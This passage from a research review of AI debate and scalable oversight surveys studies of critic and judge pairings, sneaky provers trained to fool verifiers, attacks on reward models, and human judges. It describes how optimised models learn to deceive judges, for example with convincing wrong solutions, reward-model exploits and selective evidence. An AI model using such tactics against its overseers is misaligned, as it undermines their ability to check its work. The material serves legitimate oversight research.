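The two findings may be compatible. A solver in training can learn what a fixed critic misses and exploit it on every problem, whereas best-of-*N* treats each question separately and cannot carry a trick over. Averaging each solution's score over its 50 critiques also strengthened Arcadia's ordinary critic. In a follow-up, one of the researchers found that this averaging had a large effect, while picking the harshest critique mattered little except in programming debates with rebuttals. Averaging over random views had also helped in the image experiments.

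On half of the programming questions, choosing the most damaging critique helped, mainly because stronger critiques contained numerical counterexamples. This evidence can be fragile. In one published example, the program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In a weak critique, the calculation for two points joined to a centre gave 6 moves, which matched the formula, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the calculation for the same case gave 4 moves, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

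The true answer is 5, since the first move always reaches one of the points and reaching the other takes four more moves on average. The formula is therefore wrong, and so is the counterexample that convinced the judge. The verdict was right, but a judge that accepts this calculation might also accept one stated just as confidently against a correct program.

### Which judges a critic can help

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without optimising anyone. Their critic read a proposed solution and could either agree or disagree with it, so its position carried information that Bob's lost during training. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges, on programming contests and on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. They measured the judges by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. The table also shows how often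 a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution for itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Verdicts checked, consultancy | Verdicts checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
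| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge still did its own checking. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic had no real advantage and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show whether either failure alone would stop debate from helping. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

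In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, with little change in how many correct ones it rejected. Accepting wrong solutions is especially harmful in training because it rewards the solver for being wrong. Adding a second consultant did not bring the same benefit on the programming tasks, so the gain did not come just from more text. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

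These results describe debaters that were not yet under any pressure to win. Bob also conceded often at the start of his training, and a developer who measured his usefulness then would have overestimated the value of his later objections. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking, before using debate, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. Because the value of a critic's objections can change during training, developers would need to repeat this check as training continues. The check also requires some problems with known answers.

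### Debaters that did not learn the intended game

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on a different protocol, prover–estimator debate. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one for closer examination, ideally the one on which the estimator is most mistaken. The estimator has some protection from this selection because it commits to all its probabilities first. The design is meant to stop a dishonest prover from hiding one flaw among many steps that are too hard to check.

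In Guan and Hou's experiments on QuALITY, the agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator or told it nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the strategies rewarded at equilibrium in theory and those that gradual training can learn, and they deny that small models are the whole explanation. But both agents started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model for questions about long stories. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, which made its average error look smaller than it was. Training ran for at most 100 rounds and updated the prover's weights only every fifth round, or about 20 times in all.

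The estimator also trained throughout, on labels from stronger models, so its failures are not those of a frozen judge. They show that updating the judge does not guarantee a useful debate when the agents can barely follow the protocol's rules. Running the same protocol with models that can reliably follow them would be a much better test of whether the incentives are at fault.

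## Retraining language-model judges, and what to do without true answers

Guan and Hou's estimator failed even though it trained throughout, but other researchers have had more success retraining text judges. How relevant their results are to debate depends on who supplied the labels and whether the finished judge was tested against an attacker it had not trained with.

### Judges trained on debates

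Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt in a debate update for the AI company Anthropic (2023). The debaters and the judge all started from Claude 2, and the questions came from QuALITY, whose stories the judge could not see. For each question, the debater model wrote one argument for each of two answers, without seeing the opposing argument. Its reward for each argument was the judge's score for the answer it defended minus the score for the other answer. Meanwhile, the judge learned to predict the right answer from the two arguments, using the dataset's answer key. This made it an on-policy judge, like those in the second half of the image study.

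On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge trained on the same questions without the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the gain did not come from learning which answers look plausible. It did not come from better debaters either, because every version of the judge ruled on debates by the same range of debaters. But those debaters came from the same project, and Radhakrishnan did not report training a new one against the finished judge. Even the final judge was much less accurate when the dishonest debater was stronger.

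Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, using as labels the verdicts that human judges had given in the experiments of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. Before fine-tuning, the model had agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although only half the consultants were right. The researchers then froze the judge and trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates before it. The judge was about 4 points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate earlier transcripts.

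Those 4 points are the effect of training the debaters, whose arguments the judge had never trained on. In this sense, the judge was robust to newly trained debaters, as long as they had opponents. Training consultants against the same judge made them more persuasive but did not change the judge's accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to an unmodified GPT-4o. Debaters that did better with the trained judge also did better with GPT-4o (correlation 0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned what persuades one particular judge. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when it read two opposed consultants side by side, and 77% in debate. Seeing evidence for both answers accounts for about seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate, which leaves about two for refutation.

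### Verifiers trained on deliberate mistakes

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a judge, called the verifier, on solutions written to fool it. A larger model, the prover, solved grade-school mathematics problems in one of two roles. The "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, and the "sneaky" prover for solutions with wrong answers that the verifier rated as convincing. A program compared each final answer with the known one, so the labels were easy to produce and reliable.

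Kirchner and colleagues alternated between training a verifier and training a prover. In each round, they trained a verifier from the same starting point to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training examples came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, so they included old tricks as well as new ones. They then trained the prover against this verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested the verifiers against new provers trained only to fool them, which Radhakrishnan had not done. They trained these attackers under three reward schemes. Attackers generally needed more training to beat verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, a verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all three attacks for 8,000 training steps. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, two of the attacks still worked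 until the fourth round. Kirchner and colleagues describe the tests as far from complete, and the attackers were the same kind of model as the provers used to train the verifiers.

A larger verifier was not always better. A verifier the same size as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause in either case. But if the explanation for the large verifier is right, an overseer should be wary of using a copy of the debater as its judge.

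The verifier could also learn a shortcut, much like the codes that develop between selectors and image judges. In one reward scheme, any solution that did not fit the prover's role earned a fixed penalty, and the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles. A verifier could then tell them apart without checking any mathematics. A sneaky prover that copied the helpful style would easily fool it.

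### Reward models trained against attacks

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers and usually learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. Like a frozen debate judge, it has to score text that another model has optimised to score well. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to retrain a reward model without asking people to label the attacks.

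Their method uses two reward models, the target *R*<sub>1</sub> and a second model *R*<sub>2</sub>. They trained an attacker to write a response *y* to a prompt *x* that the target rates highly and the second model rates very low. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *T*(*x*) is the target's average score for ordinary responses, λ sets how much a low score from the second model counts, and *C* is large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with an ordinary response, marked the ordinary one as better, added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, and trained a new reward model.

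The label therefore rests on the assumption that when the two models disagree sharply, the one that gives the low score is right. This usually held in attacks on three leading reward models, where human annotators agreed that the attack was the worse response in 79% to 100% of pairs. One reward model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and another to responses without punctuation. In a debate, though, an unusual but true argument could also divide two judges, and this method would then train the judge to reject it.

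In each round, Bukharin and colleagues trained a new attacker against the new reward model, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked. A language model could also train on the retrained models' scores for two to three times as many steps before the quality of its answers fell. But every attacker used the same method, and adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

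Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. Their attacker edits a response that people rejected until the reward model scores it above the one they preferred. It can make up to 512 rounds of edits and tries 256 candidates in each. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded:

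| What the reward model trained against | Simple character and word edits | Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | Word swaps suggested by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 |
| A combination of methods | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

Some protection carried over, but swaps suggested by a language model nearly always worked, whatever the training. The combined training did slow these attacks, raising the average number of rounds from 49 to 83. Tamber and colleagues found that attacks with smaller budgets make a model look more robust than it is, just as a weak Morgana does for Arthur. The labels were again easy to obtain, since they came from existing human preferences and from the rule that an edited text should not outscore the original.

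Combined training made reward models more robust, though imperfectly, and this was still useful. Tamber and colleagues trained language models on the scores of ordinary and combined-training reward models, then had another model compare the language models' answers. Those trained with the combined-training reward model won about 46% of comparisons and lost 39% to 43%.

### How fine-tuned judges age

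A judge's training data can also go out of date without any attack, because newer models write differently. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, measured this effect on judges trained to pick the correct one of two solutions to an olympiad-style mathematics problem, with labels based on known answers. They used one set of solutions from older models, which solved about 25% of the problems, and another from newer models, which solved about 45%.

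Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three base models as judges, each in three ways. All nine judges trained on the older models' solutions did worse on the newer models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on the newer solutions recovered 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Familiarity must explain at least part of the drop on newer solutions, even if they were also harder to judge, because eight of the nine judges trained on newer solutions did worse on the older ones. In the three cases tested, updating an existing judge with newer solutions reduced the drop from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

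A judge in a debate training run faces the same kind of change, but much faster, because the debaters change at every step. Singh and colleagues' solutions came from models that had never seen the judge, so the measured losses exclude anything a debater could gain by searching for the judge's weaknesses.

### What each fix requires

The fixes that researchers developed for masked inputs carry over to text judges in outline. They make different demands on an overseer:

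| Fix | True answers | Adversary | Updates to the judge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider random masks | needed for the training inputs | none | once, before the debates | the meaning of someone's choice of evidence |
| Retraining on chosen views | needed for every debate used in training | debaters that choose as the future ones will | whenever the debaters change | habits the debaters acquire later |
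| Adversarial masking | needed to aim the attacks and correct the judge | at least as strong as the future debater | after each new kind of attack | weak spots the adversary cannot find |
| Abstention | needed to train a "Don't know" answer or set a sensible threshold | a strong one, to test it | none, if several frozen judges vote | mistakes that all the judges share |

The obvious choice of adversary is the model that will take part in the debates, as in Kirchner and colleagues' game, where one model played both roles. This guarantees that the attacker has the same underlying abilities as the debater, but the guarantee covers only the current model and holds only if training brings out its full ability to deceive. Tamber and colleagues found that training a judge against an attacker restricted to one method can leave the judge open to another.

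The need for true answers is harder to avoid. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to matter most for tasks such as summarising long documents or open-ended research, which have no answer key. They think debate is more likely than repeated updates to a reward model to keep working as models improve, because the model being trained also helps the judge. That is plausible, but their experiments did not include an updated judge.

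Abstention comes closest to working without true answers. Radhakrishnan described a plan in which a debate could end undecided if neither side made a convincing case. An overseer could also withhold a verdict when several judges disagree. Bukharin and colleagues tested how well disagreement between two reward models predicts the quality of a response. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from their attacker, so disagreement is useful for flagging extreme cases but tells an overseer almost nothing about ordinary ones.

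A debater that can search against all the judges at once can also avoid the alarm. In the 36-cell game, suppose each judge gives the same wrong answer on an independent, random 1% of the 58,905 views of an image. Two judges would share about six misleading views, and a full search would find them. With three judges, only about 6% of images would have at least one such view. Real judges trained on similar data share many more mistakes than this. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses responses that fool every reward model.

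If undecided debates earn no reward during training, the debaters learn mainly from questions that the judges already find easy to settle.

### Relying on transfer from questions with known answers

One way around the shortage of labels is to train the judge on tasks with known answers, then use it on tasks without them. Anthropic planned to train debaters and a judge on several tasks with reliable answers, then freeze the judge and train debaters on a new task. The researchers would also have answers for the new task, but would use them only to check the judge. Kirchner and colleagues hoped for similar transfer, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test whether transfer occurred.

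The evidence in favour comes from small changes between training and testing. Radhakrishnan's judge improved on new questions, Arnesen and colleagues' judge remained useful with new debaters, and Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers became more resistant to new attackers. But each judge worked on only one kind of task, either stories from QuALITY or grade-school mathematics. None of these experiments shows that a judge can apply what it learned from stories to, say, research proposals.

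Even a small shift from the training problems can lower a judge's accuracy. Singh and colleagues tested their judges on new solutions to training problems and on problems the judges had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. Part of this gap probably comes from judges remembering the answers to the training problems rather than judging them better. Memory wouldn't help on questions without known answers, so accuracy on familiar problems would still be a misleading guide. Kenton and colleagues' finding that persuasion generalises more easily than mathematics is also worrying, because the debaters' tricks may transfer better than the judge's defences.

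Questions with known answers are also likely to differ from those without in ways that affect the judge's accuracy. Suppose 90% of the solutions in training are correct, and a critic raises a kind of objection that is three times as common against wrong solutions as against correct ones. The objection lowers the odds that the solution is correct from 9:1 to 3:1, so the judge learns to remain 75% confident. If only 60% of solutions to the new questions are correct, the same objection should lower the odds from 1.5:1 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. A judge that remains 75% confident will accept solutions it should reject, even though the objection is as informative as before.

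Balancing correct and incorrect examples, as Kirchner and colleagues did, stops the judge from learning the wrong starting odds, but somebody still has to estimate the right ones. The strength of an objection may also change, and balancing doesn't fix that. Elasky and colleagues' check of whether the critic outperforms the judge also needs some true answers, but a labelled sample far too small for training might be enough for it. The check would have to be fairly sensitive, because Lechner and colleagues showed that a few wrong verdicts can sometimes cause many more mistakes in what the debaters learn.

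These studies therefore give reasonable support for expecting a judge to transfer to new questions of a familiar kind, with some loss of accuracy. They give reason to hope, but no direct evidence, that it will also transfer to a kind of question for which it has never been given a correct answer.

### People as judges

Human judges have an advantage over networks because an overseer can simply tell them that each side picked its evidence to win. Laboratory experiments suggest that many people don't make full use of this information.

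Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the simplest form of the persuasion game from economics. One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the guesser earned more when it was accurate. If guessers had been sceptical of silence, hiding any number but the lowest would have been pointless. In practice, players hid low numbers, and many guessers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

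Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied people who had to estimate an average from a selected set of signals. A substantial share averaged only the signals they could see. Further tests suggested that people often did not think of the missing signals, and the mistake was more common in more complicated problems. A judge reading quotations from a long story faces a much more complicated version of this problem.

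Feedback seems to help more than a warning, but it requires knowing the true answers. If nobody can answer the questions being overseen, people can practice only on other questions, and the overseer must again rely on that practice transferring.

Debate also helps people because an opponent can point out what the first speaker omitted. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after a session with GPT-4o, which acted either as two debaters or as one consultant. Each protocol had 448 sessions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but changed little with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

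The average effect of consultancy was near zero because large effects in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. When the consultant argued for the truth, 74.7% of judges who started out wrong ended up right, but when the consultant argued for a false claim, only 49.3% of judges who started out right stayed right. Overall, judges were better than chance at recognising a good case. Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Those with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The consultants could use misleading arguments as well as selected evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from selection.

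Carro, Mester and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), using claims about unfamiliar technologies such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

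The improvement in debate is statistically significant, but debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, so the final gap of about 9 points has a standard error of nearly 8. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. Rahman and colleagues' larger study is better evidence that debate helps people more than consultancy does.

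Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help models acting as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models were far more accurate than the human judges before and after the debates, although the experimenters had arranged for about half of the humans to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

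An overseer who can't retrain human judges can still use more of them. When groups of human judges combined their verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best human result in the study. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of language-model judges, even when more judges were added.
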